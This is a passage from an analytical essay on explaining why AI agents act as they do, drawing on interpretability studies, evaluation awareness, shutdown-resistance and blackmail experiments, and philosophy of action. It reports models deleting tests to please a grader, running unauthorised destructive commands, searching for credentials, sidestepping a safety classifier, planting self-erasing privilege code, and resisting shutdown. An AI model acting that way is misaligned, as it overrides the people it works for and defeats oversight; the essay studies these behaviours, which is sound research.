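The figures don't show that either model recognised tests more often than the other. If each description had an independent 0.3% chance of a false alarm, about 14% of transcripts with 50 descriptions would contain at least one (1 − 0.997⁵⁰). The difference between 4% and 0.3% could therefore come entirely from counting transcripts for one figure and descriptions for the other. In both of the Opus 4.6 coding transcripts that the method flagged, the user was discussing how to design evaluations, so the concept was active because of the topic.

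Verbalized awareness in Opus 4.6 was above 5% in only one of the 16 evaluations, a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer. In that scenario, the verbalizer found less awareness than the model had written down. The sample was only fifty tokens from a reply several thousand tokens long, but the descriptions didn't mention the model's suspicion even right next to the words that expressed it. The verbalizer can therefore miss awareness that the model has put in writing, and the 83.0% of turns without any sign in Claude Mythos Preview probably overestimates how often that model had no suspicion.

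Since no one can observe what a model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure changed in the expected direction. It was higher on tests than in real use, and it stayed the same or fell when they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Both results would also appear if the verbalizer, rather than the model, was recognising the tests, because the text changed too.

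Their other manipulation is harder to explain that way. They added a direction connected with being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it, during six evaluations. The measure rose or fell accordingly in all six, including some in which the model never wrote about being tested. This shows that the verbalizer responds to something in the activations, but not that the model believes it is being tested when that something is present. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons, since a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. Anthropic has also suppressed such directions in Claude Mythos Preview to see whether its behaviour changes, which tests whether the model acts on what it seems to have noticed.

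## What it takes to say the system acted for that reason

Suppose further tests had shown that Claude Mythos Preview noticed it had no deletion tool, and that it would not have emptied the files if it hadn't noticed. It still wouldn't follow that the model emptied them for that reason, because a thought can cause an action without being the reason for it.

### The climber who let go

Donald Davidson gave the best-known example of a reason causing behavior without the person acting for that reason in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows he could be if he loosened his hold. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber's wish and belief caused the fall, and they would also have been a reason to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason because he never chose to let go.

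According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Davidson held that we explain an action by a desire and a belief about how the action would satisfy it. Larry, for example, goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want cream soda and know that the barber sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, even if he went only for the haircut. For Davidson, the reason Larry acted for is the one that caused him to go. Philosophers who reject this view need another way to distinguish the reason someone acted for from other reasons they had, a problem now known as Davidson's Challenge.

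The climber example shows that being the cause is not enough. The philosopher Bill Brewer writes that "the reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant" in this case. The wish and the belief make sense of letting go, but the fact that they make sense of it plays no part in loosening the climber's grip. Another frightening thought might have loosened it just as well.

Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, distinguishes the climber, who does nothing intentionally, from people who do act and get the result they wanted, but not in the way they intended. For example, a gunman shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

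Both kinds of accident could happen to an agent. Suppose it tries to call the missing tool, and the long error message disrupts its output so much that it writes an empty file instead of the edited one it was about to write. The missing tool led to the empty file and would have been a sensible reason to empty it, but the agent didn't empty it for that reason. Or suppose its command to empty the files crashes a program, which deletes them when it restarts, so the agent gets the deletion it wanted but not in the way it planned.

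Philosophers have proposed several accounts of the right kind of causing. One is that an intentional movement is sensitive to circumstances, whereas the climber's hands would have done the same thing if the rope had been stickier, or if he had realised that a safety latch was holding it to his hips. Harry Frankfurt proposed that guidance during the movement matters, and not only what set it off. Others require the result to come about as the person planned, but Keil objects that events nearly always depart a little from our plans, which leave out most of the details.

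Keil argues that scientists could not identify a deviant causal chain just by tracing it in full, because the distinction between normal and deviant chains does not exist in nature. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effects only in that nobody wants them. A chemist could not tell from the molecules which effects were side effects. Similarly, a researcher who traced every step from the missing tool to the emptied files would still have to know what the system was aiming at, and whether the steps depended on that aim, to tell whether the chain was deviant.

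Davidson thought it hopeless to specify in general the right kind of causal route from a reason to an action, and Keil agrees. But investigators don't need a general definition if they can test particular cases. Even philosophers who deny that reasons are causes offer a test. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it without the taste but not without the health benefits, she ate it for her health. An investigator can try such variations on an AI system without first deciding whether reasons are causes.

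### What "therefore" requires

For the emptied files, "therefore" implies that registering the missing tool made a difference to what the model did, and that it did so by bearing on an aim the model had. Researchers can test the first part by swapping or removing activations. To test the second, they can keep the tool missing in every run and change whether emptying the files would serve the aim:

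| What the agent knows, besides that the tool is missing | If it empties files to finish the change | If a missing tool merely triggers emptying |
|---|---|---|
| Empty files will crash the program | tries something else or reports the problem | empties the files |
| Another command can delete files | uses that command | empties the files |
| The user no longer wants the files gone | leaves them alone | empties the files |

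These runs would show that the agent was pursuing a goal, but not whether that goal was to help the user or to pass a check. To tell the two apart, researchers would need runs with a crash that the check doesn't detect.

Claude Mythos Preview also provides a real case of Davidson's Challenge. The task instructions had said that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass. The model justified deleting a test file by writing that the file was old and redundant, without mentioning grading. But the activation verbalizer produced descriptions such as "grading will check this" on about a tenth of the tokens.

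The deletion makes sense whether the model acted because the file was redundant or because the grader cared about other tests, just as Larry's trip makes sense whether he went for the haircut or the soda. Anthropic trusts the signal about grading because it recurs so often, even though no feature for awareness of a grader was active. But Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader had any effect. One test would be to drop the line about reward and count how often the model still deletes the file. Another would be to describe the file as current and see whether the model keeps it.

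### Calm before a destructive command

Anthropic did run causal tests on another behaviour. It studied coding sessions in which the model, without proper authorisation, did something hard or impossible to reverse. In some cases it overwrote another developer's work, changed a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis, or posted private credentials publicly. The model tended to push through obstacles when it should have stopped and asked.

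When the model continued real transcripts from just before a destructive action, writing out its reasoning generally made it less destructive. The researchers therefore looked for the internal representations that encouraged or discouraged such reasoning. They used an earlier version of the model, in which the problem was more pronounced.

They steered with a large panel of directions that they expected to be relevant. Besides features, the panel contained emotion vectors, which they had derived from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion. It also contained persona vectors, which they had derived by prompting models to act with different personalities. The effects ran as follows:

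- Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", reduced written deliberation and increased destructive actions.
- Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions.
- Personas connected with rigour, such as "cautious", "perfectionist" and "analytical", had the same effect as the negative emotions.

Anthropic did not quite expect the results for emotions. It suggests a comparison with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act when in a bad mood. On this reading, the positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, and the negative ones push it to stop and think.

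Steering can put a network into states it would never reach by itself, so the researchers also looked at runs without steering. They compared the model's activations just before a destructive command with those just before it paused to think in otherwise similar transcripts. Before destructive commands, the vectors for positive emotions were more active on average, and those for negative emotions and rigorous personas were less active.

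This agreement makes it unlikely that the steering results were an artefact. But the two groups of transcripts differ both in whether the model did something destructive and in whether it paused. The vectors may therefore correspond to acting without pausing, whether or not the action is harmful. A comparison with transcripts in which the model issued harmless commands without pausing would help settle this.

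The steering results support the claim that the system was calm and therefore overwrote the branch, but calm is a cause here, not something the system noticed. In a situational explanation, what the actor notices is a fact about its circumstances, which it can get right or wrong. Being calm is not a view about anything in the coding session, and it does not count in favour of overwriting a colleague's work. Similarly, a nurse at the end of a long shift may forget to ask someone to read the numbers back to her. Tiredness explains the omission, but it was her reason only if she noticed that she was tired and decided to save herself the effort.

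The calm might itself come from something the agent noticed. Suppose the tests begin to pass, which activates the positive vectors, and the agent then overwrites the branch without pausing. "It noticed that the tests were passing and therefore overwrote the branch" would then describe a real causal chain, but the agent would be in the same position as the climber, because passing tests are no reason to overwrite anything.

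*Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), a study of how to diagnose worrying behaviour in language models, offers a better way to classify such causes. It separates motivating factors, which give the model something to act for, from enabling factors, which influence whether it acts on motives it already has. Calm looks like an enabling factor. A situational explanation can include it through its effect on attention, which is part of local rationality. For example, engineers can use the explanation "The agent was trying to publish its work and didn't stop to consider whether anyone else was using the branch." They could respond by requiring written deliberation before any irreversible command, without knowing anything about emotion vectors.

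### A feature that worked both ways

Features whose names sound like motives are easier to mistake for reasons than moods are. In the missing-credentials episode, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off, and peaked when the model proposed using low-level tools to read another program's memory. An investigator might conclude that the model was drawn to risky methods, or that it knew the method was risky and went ahead anyway.

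Anthropic found that steering the feature in either direction reduced the search for credentials. When the researchers amplified it, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. When they subtracted it, the model didn't consider looking in the other program's memory and continued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the unwanted action more common, while stronger amplification led to refusals.

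The researchers propose that the feature represents both the idea of the risky action and a negative connotation. A small amount of the feature makes the idea more prominent, so the system is more likely to act on it, while a large amount triggers refusal. They note that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all unpleasant and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. This is weak evidence, because the similarity for these three is only 0.13 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

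Steering a feature in only one direction could mislead an investigator. Suppose a model searches for credentials in 60 of 100 continuations without steering, in 10 when the feature is subtracted and in 15 when it is amplified. A researcher who only subtracted the feature would conclude that it drives the search, while one who only amplified it would conclude that it restrains the model. To describe what the feature does, either researcher would have to steer in both directions at several strengths and record what the model does when it doesn't search.

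If the feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" in the emptied-files episode works like the one for risky code, it may have made the workaround more likely at the level it reached, even though its label sounds like something that would hold the model back. A higher level would then have led to a refusal, so researchers would learn little about the original run by strongly amplifying the feature. They would learn more by removing exactly the amount that was present and seeing what changed.

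A label can also describe the action accurately but mislead about the motive. In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that this was right, then planned a script with a place for the setting and a comment telling the user to add it when starting the program. Features for evasion, secrecy and violating policy were active, although the text mentioned none of these. But the verbalizer described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate, with phrases such as "deferring the flag to the user is the right call".

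Anthropic concludes that the features reflected that the model was getting around a check, not that it thought this was wrong. The model probably did not want to hide what it was doing, though the secrecy features could naturally be read that way. The classifier blocked the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

### Whether the goal outweighed the risk

Anthropic speculates that the model searched for credentials because its "desire to accomplish the user's goals outweighs its risk assessment of its actions". As evidence, it cites features connected with determination. After each error, a feature for persisting after failure was active, along with others for falling back on another method and changing approach. A feature that responds to phrases like "jackpot" became more active as the model came closer to success.

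"Outweighs" suggests that the goal is weighed against the risk. In the simplest version, increasing the sense of risk should make the search rarer and reducing it should make the search more common. But both adding to and subtracting from the feature for risky code made the search rarer. The proposed double role can explain this, since subtracting may also remove the idea of the risky method. If the feature does have both roles, it is not a clean measure of how risky the model judged the action to be.

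There is less evidence for the drive to finish. Anthropic reports no steering of the persistence features in this episode. If that drive outweighed the risk, damping those features should make the model give up sooner. Even that result would not show whose goal the model was pursuing, because a feature for persisting after failure could be active in a model that wants to help the user, one that expects a reward, or one that has learned to keep trying.

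Another possible explanation is that the user's reply, "But you did it before!", led the model to infer that it was entitled to the credentials or that they must be within reach. If so, it misjudged its situation, and there was less risk for the goal to outweigh. Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, though it did find that the model represented them as unsafe or as crossing a boundary. Researchers could test this explanation by changing the reply to "Then leave it unsigned for now" or "I don't know whether you're allowed to sign it" and resampling.

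### Suppressing the idea of a test

When a model behaves well during testing, investigators also need to know why. A model that refused because it noticed it was being tested is much less reassuring than one that refused because it noticed the request was dangerous.

To test which is closer to the truth, Anthropic derived three directions from pairs of prompts. The pairs contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and agents that behave differently under observation with agents that don't. It then subtracted these directions from the activations of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during automated audits, at about the highest strength that didn't produce strange outputs.

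Any change to the activations might make a model behave worse, so the researchers repeated the experiment with control directions unrelated to testing. One pair of control sentences described a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Subtracting the directions connected with testing moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model write less often about being tested. Cooperation with people trying to misuse the model increased most. Deception and cooperation with harmful instructions from operators increased less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The control directions had weaker or statistically insignificant effects. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less often than two earlier Claude models did without it.

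The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of this size would have had the same effect, but they don't show what the subtracted directions represent. Recognising a test often involves suspecting that a user is not what they seem, and that suspicion is also a good reason to refuse a harmful request. The steering may have made the model less suspicious in general, which would fit with its largest effect being on misuse. Researchers could check whether the steered model is also more easily fooled by, for example, a forged invoice in an office task that looks nothing like a safety test.

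### Changing the situation instead

Instead of steering the network in a fixed situation, investigators can change the situation and leave the network alone. This comes closer to the form of a situational explanation, because they are changing facts that the agent could notice and that engineers could alter.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had models solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. Saying that such a model "noticed that it was about to be shut down and therefore resisted" leaves open whether it was trying to survive or to finish the problems.

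In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried to separate these aims in Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately after the warning, except in the last version, where it only had to shut down when instructed.

| Version | Complied |
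|---|---|
| No instruction in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No conflict: the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three versions, over about 500 runs each.

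The version without a conflict is the most informative about the model's aim. Once the model has submitted its answers, a shutdown no longer interferes with the task but still ends the model's existence on that machine, so a model trying to survive would still have a reason to resist. The model's written reasoning also suggests that it resisted to protect its work on the task. In the version with 84% compliance, whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its progress.

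The warning about a replacement was a limited test because clear instructions had already raised compliance to 100%, so a weak wish to survive could have gone undetected. Adding the warning to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test. The clarified instructions also made two changes at once. They gave the shutdown priority, and they told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes requested none in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown. Even 1,000 runs without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 0.3%.

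Google DeepMind claims only that this environment provides little evidence of self-preservation, not that it has ruled it out. Palisade's attempts at clearer instructions did not eliminate resistance. The model also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, doing so in 33% of noncompliant runs in the first version and 89% in the second. In these runs, it may have interpreted the message as a trick.

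A commenter on the post objected that a behaviour's underlying reasoning isn't harmless just because a prompt can stop the behaviour. A model can reach almost any goal more easily if it isn't switched off, so it might reason its way to resisting shutdown on many tasks, yet still obey an explicit instruction to allow it. Someone replied that the narrow thought that this shutdown would interrupt this task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, for which the experiments gave no evidence. The commenter answered that the general tendency would consist of the same narrow reasoning applied to more situations. Both seem to agree that the model resisted for the sake of its task, but they disagree about how worrying that is.

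A few versions of one scenario can't show how a model generally responds to its circumstances. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of the situation independently across 11 scenarios and collected over 600,000 responses from 23 models. They estimated how much each feature changed the odds that a model would do something people had not authorized. In one scenario, the model decides which messages a chief executive should see, and an unauthorized action would be to suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the model.

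Giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, made such behaviour more likely in 92% of the cases with a significant effect. Whether the act would achieve anything made little difference. If a model suppresses a message to avoid being replaced, it should do so less often when suppressing it would not help. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models respond to striking elements of the story more than to consequences. But they mention conflicts and threats more conspicuously than whether the act would work, and they don't know whether the models formed the intended belief about that.

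In general, when a test changes the situation, the researcher knows what changed in the prompt but has to guess what changed in the model's view of the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manage to model what the systems believed or were trying to bring about. A test inside the network could help, for example by checking whether a measure of the relevant belief differs between the two versions of the prompt.

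An edit can also have no visible effect until other motives are removed. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, the language model Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve a fundraising email to investors. It found in the company's documents that the main client was using the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar, and in 65% of runs it added a warning to the email. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with harmless content, it never did. Removing only the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, and removing several kinds of content together reduced it to about 3%. Changing the setting from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other motives had been removed.

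The model disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If it had acted from a general concern about surveillance, the recipient should have mattered little. The researchers conclude that the recipient's financial stake plays a part. No single reason explains these results, and an investigator who stopped after the first successful edit would have reported ethical concern as the whole reason.

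*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026) warns that investigations of badly designed scenarios often stop at features of the scenario, such as conflicting instructions, without reaching the model's motives. In the shutdown case, though, the conflicting instructions were a large part of the explanation, and a developer would need to fix them.

### What the model's own account adds

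Most of these investigations began with what the model had written. Gemini's reasoning, for example, suggested that it was trying to save its work, so the researchers designed versions of the task to test that. Written reasoning is a good source of hypotheses because it can include considerations that an investigator would not have thought of, but it doesn't show whether a stated reason influenced what the model did.

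*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a scenario in which an agent faces replacement and can blackmail a man over an affair. Four reasoning models often wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" before blackmailing him. For each model, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They had the model continue 100 times from each sentence and compared what it did with and without that sentence's content.

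Models often repeat a removed idea later, so the researchers kept resampling until it stayed out. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. The distributions of outcomes with and without them differed by about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two possible outcomes, a difference of 0.002 would correspond to a blackmail rate falling from 63% to 60%. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

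Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival mostly rationalise a decision that comes from recognising the leverage and forming a plan. This seems right about the statements but less certain about the motive, because every continuation began with a prompt that threatened the agent with replacement, and that threat could influence the model without a sentence about survival. To test the motive, researchers have to remove the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues varied threats in their scenarios and found less consistent effects than those of conflicting goals.

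The effect of editing a model's reasoning also depends on where the new text comes from. Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail changed the model's behavior little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. An investigator who replaced a stated reason with a handwritten one could therefore wrongly conclude that the model's reasoning doesn't influence its actions.

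Written reasoning can also carry an influence that it never mentions. The researchers gave a smaller model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the reasoning, sentence by sentence, into a prompt without the hint. The more of it they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to reconsider. In the reasoning they examined, the word "Wait" was 30% less common when there was a hint. Like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings, the model gave reasons that had some influence but left out the hint that had biased them.

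The reason a model cites most often may not be the one that affects its behaviour most. Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives for warning the investors, and the ethical content had the largest effect on its behaviour, though it was not the reason the model cited most often.

Asking the model afterwards is even less reliable. A reader's comment on *Why Did My Model Do That?* points to an experiment in which a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, read a file containing a secret number. When the researchers continued the same run and asked whether this had been legitimate, the model said yes 80% of the time, but it never did when they presented the same transcript as someone else's. The commenter doubts that a model with such inconsistent answers has a fixed motive. But the question asked for a justification, and people also judge their own conduct more kindly than a stranger's. The inconsistency shows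 that the model's later verdict can't establish why it read the file, but it doesn't show that the model had no reason.

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action, so *Model Incrimination* (2026) relies on agreement between independent experiments. It attributes the shortcuts that Kimi K2 Thinking takes to a disposition towards less effort. It also tries to show that the model doesn't believe these shortcuts go against the user's wishes. The tests found no sign of such a belief, but confounding factors meant they couldn't confidently rule it out.

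## What makes an explanation of one action a lesson for others

Suppose investigators have established that an agent emptied some files because it noticed that a deletion tool was missing. They have explained one run of one agent. Engineers who run other agents on other tasks want to know what to expect from their own systems and what to do about it, but the explanation may not help them with either.

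### A conditional with a range

A lesson is a conditional that has a stated range and names something a reader can change. It has this form:

In situations of kind S, systems of kind A that meet X tend to do Y, and changing Z makes Y more or less likely.

For the nurse with the dead scanner, the lesson might read: "On evening shifts, nurses whose scanner fails when a dose is due tend to type in the numbers by hand, and a spare scanner on the ward makes this less common." Its range is nurses on evening shifts, and a reader can change whether the ward has a spare scanner.

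Geiger and colleagues adopt a view of explanation that comes close to this. On their view, someone explains an outcome by identifying what made a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and making some control over it possible, at least in principle. For an explanation to be a lesson, its answers must also hold for cases nobody has investigated, and the reader must have that control.

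A true explanation of one action can fail to be a lesson for others because its cause will not come up again. For example, an agent might empty files because, an hour earlier in the same conversation, the user had praised it for emptying a log. No other team will have that conversation. They might learn from a broader claim, such as that praise for one workaround makes similar workarounds more likely, but someone would have to test that claim, since the single run is evidence only for the narrow one.

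A true explanation of one run may also fail to predict the next, because the behavior may occur only some of the time. Suppose an agent without a deletion tool empties files in 3 of 100 reruns, and never does so when it has the tool. "It emptied the files because the tool was missing" is then true of those three runs, but a reader who expected the same from the next run would be wrong 97 times in 100. The finding is still useful, because a company with 10,000 such runs a month should expect about 300 sets of emptied files. Readers can make that estimate only if the investigators report the rate along with the explanation.

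Finally, the cause may be real and recurrent but outside the reader's control. "It emptied the files because its training rewarded workarounds" could be a lesson for the developer. A company that rents the model can't retrain it, so the explanation gives it at most a reason to choose another model or limit what the agent can do.

### Nurses, copies and versions

Nurses who tell colleagues a story about a dead scanner rarely say where the story applies. Their colleagues can roughly work that out because they have had similar training, want the same thing for their patients and know what a medicine round is like. They would also recognise an exception, such as a ward where a pharmacist checks every dose.

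Pooled cases can do the same for a whole profession. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, cites the Closed Claims Project, which turned pooled data on medical malpractice into best practices that helped to sharply reduce deaths. Different people applied those practices, but they did the same kind of work as the people in the original cases, in much the same way.

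An engineer who reads about someone else's agent can't rely on shared goals and training in this way. But if both engineers' agents run the same version of the same model, they have identical weights, the numbers set by training. The same input therefore gives each copy the same probabilities for what it writes next, apart from small differences in how the hardware calculates. If one copy empties files in 86% of reruns of a given task, the others will do so at about the same rate.

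This means that lessons about a model carry over unusually well, and so do its faults. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of deployments depend on just three providers of models, so a defect at one provider could cause losses for many companies at once. Many of the people behind the plan work for insurers or a company that underwrites AI risk, and would gain from a market for AI insurance, but the point about shared defects doesn't depend on that.

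If the reader's agent has identical weights, it has the same mechanism, but whether anything triggers it depends on how the agent is used. Each company writes its own instructions, connects its own tools and gives the agent its own tasks, so a copy that empties files in a code repository when a tool is missing may never encounter a missing tool at a travel agency.

The mechanism itself can differ in a new version of a model. Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with the version that had learned only to predict text, and tried to trace changes in unwanted behaviour to changes in particular features. The causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, and Anthropic found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and how much its activity had shifted. These results did not support the simplest explanation, that a feature promoting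 the behaviour had become more active.

Suppose that in one version of a system, amplifying a feature labelled "workaround" raises the number of runs with emptied files from 40 in 100 to 60, while in the next version amplifying the same feature lowers it from 40 to 25. Engineers who had learned from the first version to damp the feature would make the newer one worse, and they could not tell this from the label.

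Whole patterns of behaviour can also disappear between versions. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview needed to edit files it did not have permission to edit. It gave itself unauthorised privileges by planting code in a configuration file, and it designed the code to remove itself afterwards. Anthropic has not observed this kind of cover-up in the final version. An explanation of why the early version did this could be correct and still be a poor guide to what the final version will do.

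However, the facts about the surroundings in a situational explanation often still hold when the facts about the actor no longer do. Anyone who can write to that configuration file can gain those privileges, whichever model is running, and an engineer can close the gap without knowing anything about the model.

### What set the action off and what built the response

The tool team and the people who train the next model both ask why the agent emptied the files, but they need different kinds of explanation. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished the two in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. When a room cools, a thermostat closes a switch and the furnace lights. The fall in temperature explains why the furnace lit when it did, and Dretske called it the triggering cause. He called the electrician's wiring the structuring cause, because it explains why a fall in temperature lights the furnace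 instead of, for example, opening the garage door.

The missing tool is the triggering cause of the emptied files. The structuring cause is whatever in the model's training made it respond to a missing tool by emptying files instead of reporting the problem. A circuit corresponds to the wiring, not to either cause. It shows how the trigger leads to the action, but someone who knew the whole circuit might still not know what had removed the tool or how the model came to have that circuit.

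Dretske also used the distinction to argue that what an inner state indicates can explain behaviour, because learning gave the state control over movement on account of what it indicates. If he was right, "it emptied the files because it registered that the tool was missing" is partly a claim that some state came to guide the agent during training because it correlated with missing tools. Nobody has tested this for Claude Mythos Preview.

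Ezell and colleagues make a similar distinction in their framework for incidents. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, and include training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and scaffolding (the code that passes text and commands between the model and its tools). Contextual factors, such as an unclear task, an unavailable tool or a web page with false information, belong to a particular use. Ezell and colleagues expect the two categories to overlap in places, and advise investigators to classify a factor in whichever way most helps them find a remedy.

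Training data is the structuring cause that developers can most easily change. Anthropic had difficulty tying changes in behaviour to particular internal representations, but had some success with the much simpler method of searching the training data for key phrases or commands from an unwanted behaviour. In some cases it found material that had reinforced closely related actions. Anthropic suggests that at least some of the changes may be best understood in this way, without appeal to more general mechanisms inside the network. Half-translated training examples similarly explained why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian.

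Such a search finds data that resembles the behaviour, but only retraining the model without that data would show that the behaviour depended on it. The search is also more likely to find specific explanations than general ones. If a model learned to push past obstacles from thousands of episodes with no wording in common, searching for a key phrase would not find them.

An AI system's behavior may sometimes have no single cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes to training "had looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to the flattery when combined.

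The emptied files are an unusual case because the episode took place during training. The bug triggered one workaround, and if training rewarded that run, the run also helped shape how the model responds the next time a tool is missing. Anthropic's worry about restrictions concerns this second effect, in which the episode acts as a structuring cause.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

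The range of a lesson would be easier to state if the mechanism behind an action showed where the pattern will hold. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether it can by trying to predict which of a language model's answers would be right. They gave Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks, including judging whether a price lies between two others, completing a sentence with the right one of two names, and answering multiple-choice questions. They also made two unfamiliar versions of each task, for example by changing the currency, the language or the wording. The model was less accurate on all ten of these versions, by between 1 and 27 percentage points.

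Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, builds on causal abstraction. In the task with two names, the high-level model has a variable for whether the giver comes first or second in the sentence. The method works in four steps:

1. Take familiar sentences that the model completes correctly, and use distributed alignment search to find the directions in its activations that carry this variable.
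2. Run the model on a new sentence, perhaps in another language, and record its values along those directions.
3. Put these values into several of the familiar sentences.
4. Check whether the model now completes the familiar sentences with the names that the high-level model predicts.

If it does, the new sentence has produced a proper value of the variable, and the method predicts that the model will answer correctly. If it doesn't, the model has probably stopped following the procedure that worked before.

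Huang and colleagues compared this with two common alternatives. One measures confidence by the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe to recognise right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The confidence scores are the best of the four variants tried.

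| Unfamiliar version | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Two names, new language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar versions and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. On prices, the probe scored 0.96 on familiar questions, better than counterfactual simulation, but 0.63 when the currency changed, so testing it on dollars alone would not have revealed the problem. A cruder form of counterfactual simulation, which compares the first few words of the output instead of extracting the answer, scored only 0.62 on the new currency, so the method's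 advantage depends on knowing how to extract the answer.

The method is also less useful where researchers know less. Multiple-choice questions on law and algebra, for example, share little except their format, and on familiar questions of this kind the method did no better than confidence.

Sets of directions that performed better in swaps generally predicted correctness better. But some representations in early layers passed nearly every swap and predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The same could be true of a representation that a tool is missing. If an agent registers the absence in every run, then empties the files in some runs and reports the problem in others, the variable is real and causally active but doesn't distinguish the two kinds of run.

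All these tasks have a right answer and a procedure that researchers had mostly worked out beforehand, while an agent deciding what to do about a missing tool has neither. However, the idea of checking whether the mechanism behind a lesson is operating in each new case still applies.

Detecting failures to generalise is still a significant challenge for current interpretability, according to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026). The paper suggests that a promising approach is to test whether a model's internals stay the same under chosen changes to the input, but researchers then have to guess which changes will matter when the model is in use.

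In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks on live websites, with a list of the actions available on each page. Of the agent's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't contain, when it could have clicked on "Shop". When it made these errors, it had typically settled on a strategy, such as searching, that the page did not offer.

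A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could often predict an invented action before the model had written anything, scoring 0.80 on the same scale as above. Steering at a slightly later point, along a direction from a similar probe, corrected up to 85% of invented actions but turned 7% of valid ones into invented ones. At the rates in the sample, steering would reduce the number of invented actions per 1,000 from about 326 to about 96. A corrected action was on the list but may still have been a poor choice.

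Aghzal and colleagues then changed the list of available actions from JSON to a numbered list. The actions were the same, but the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction had depended on how the prompt presented the actions, as well as on whether the agent was about to invent an action. A company that used the steering vector but formatted its lists differently would be outside the conditions in which the result held, and might not realise that the result had such limits.

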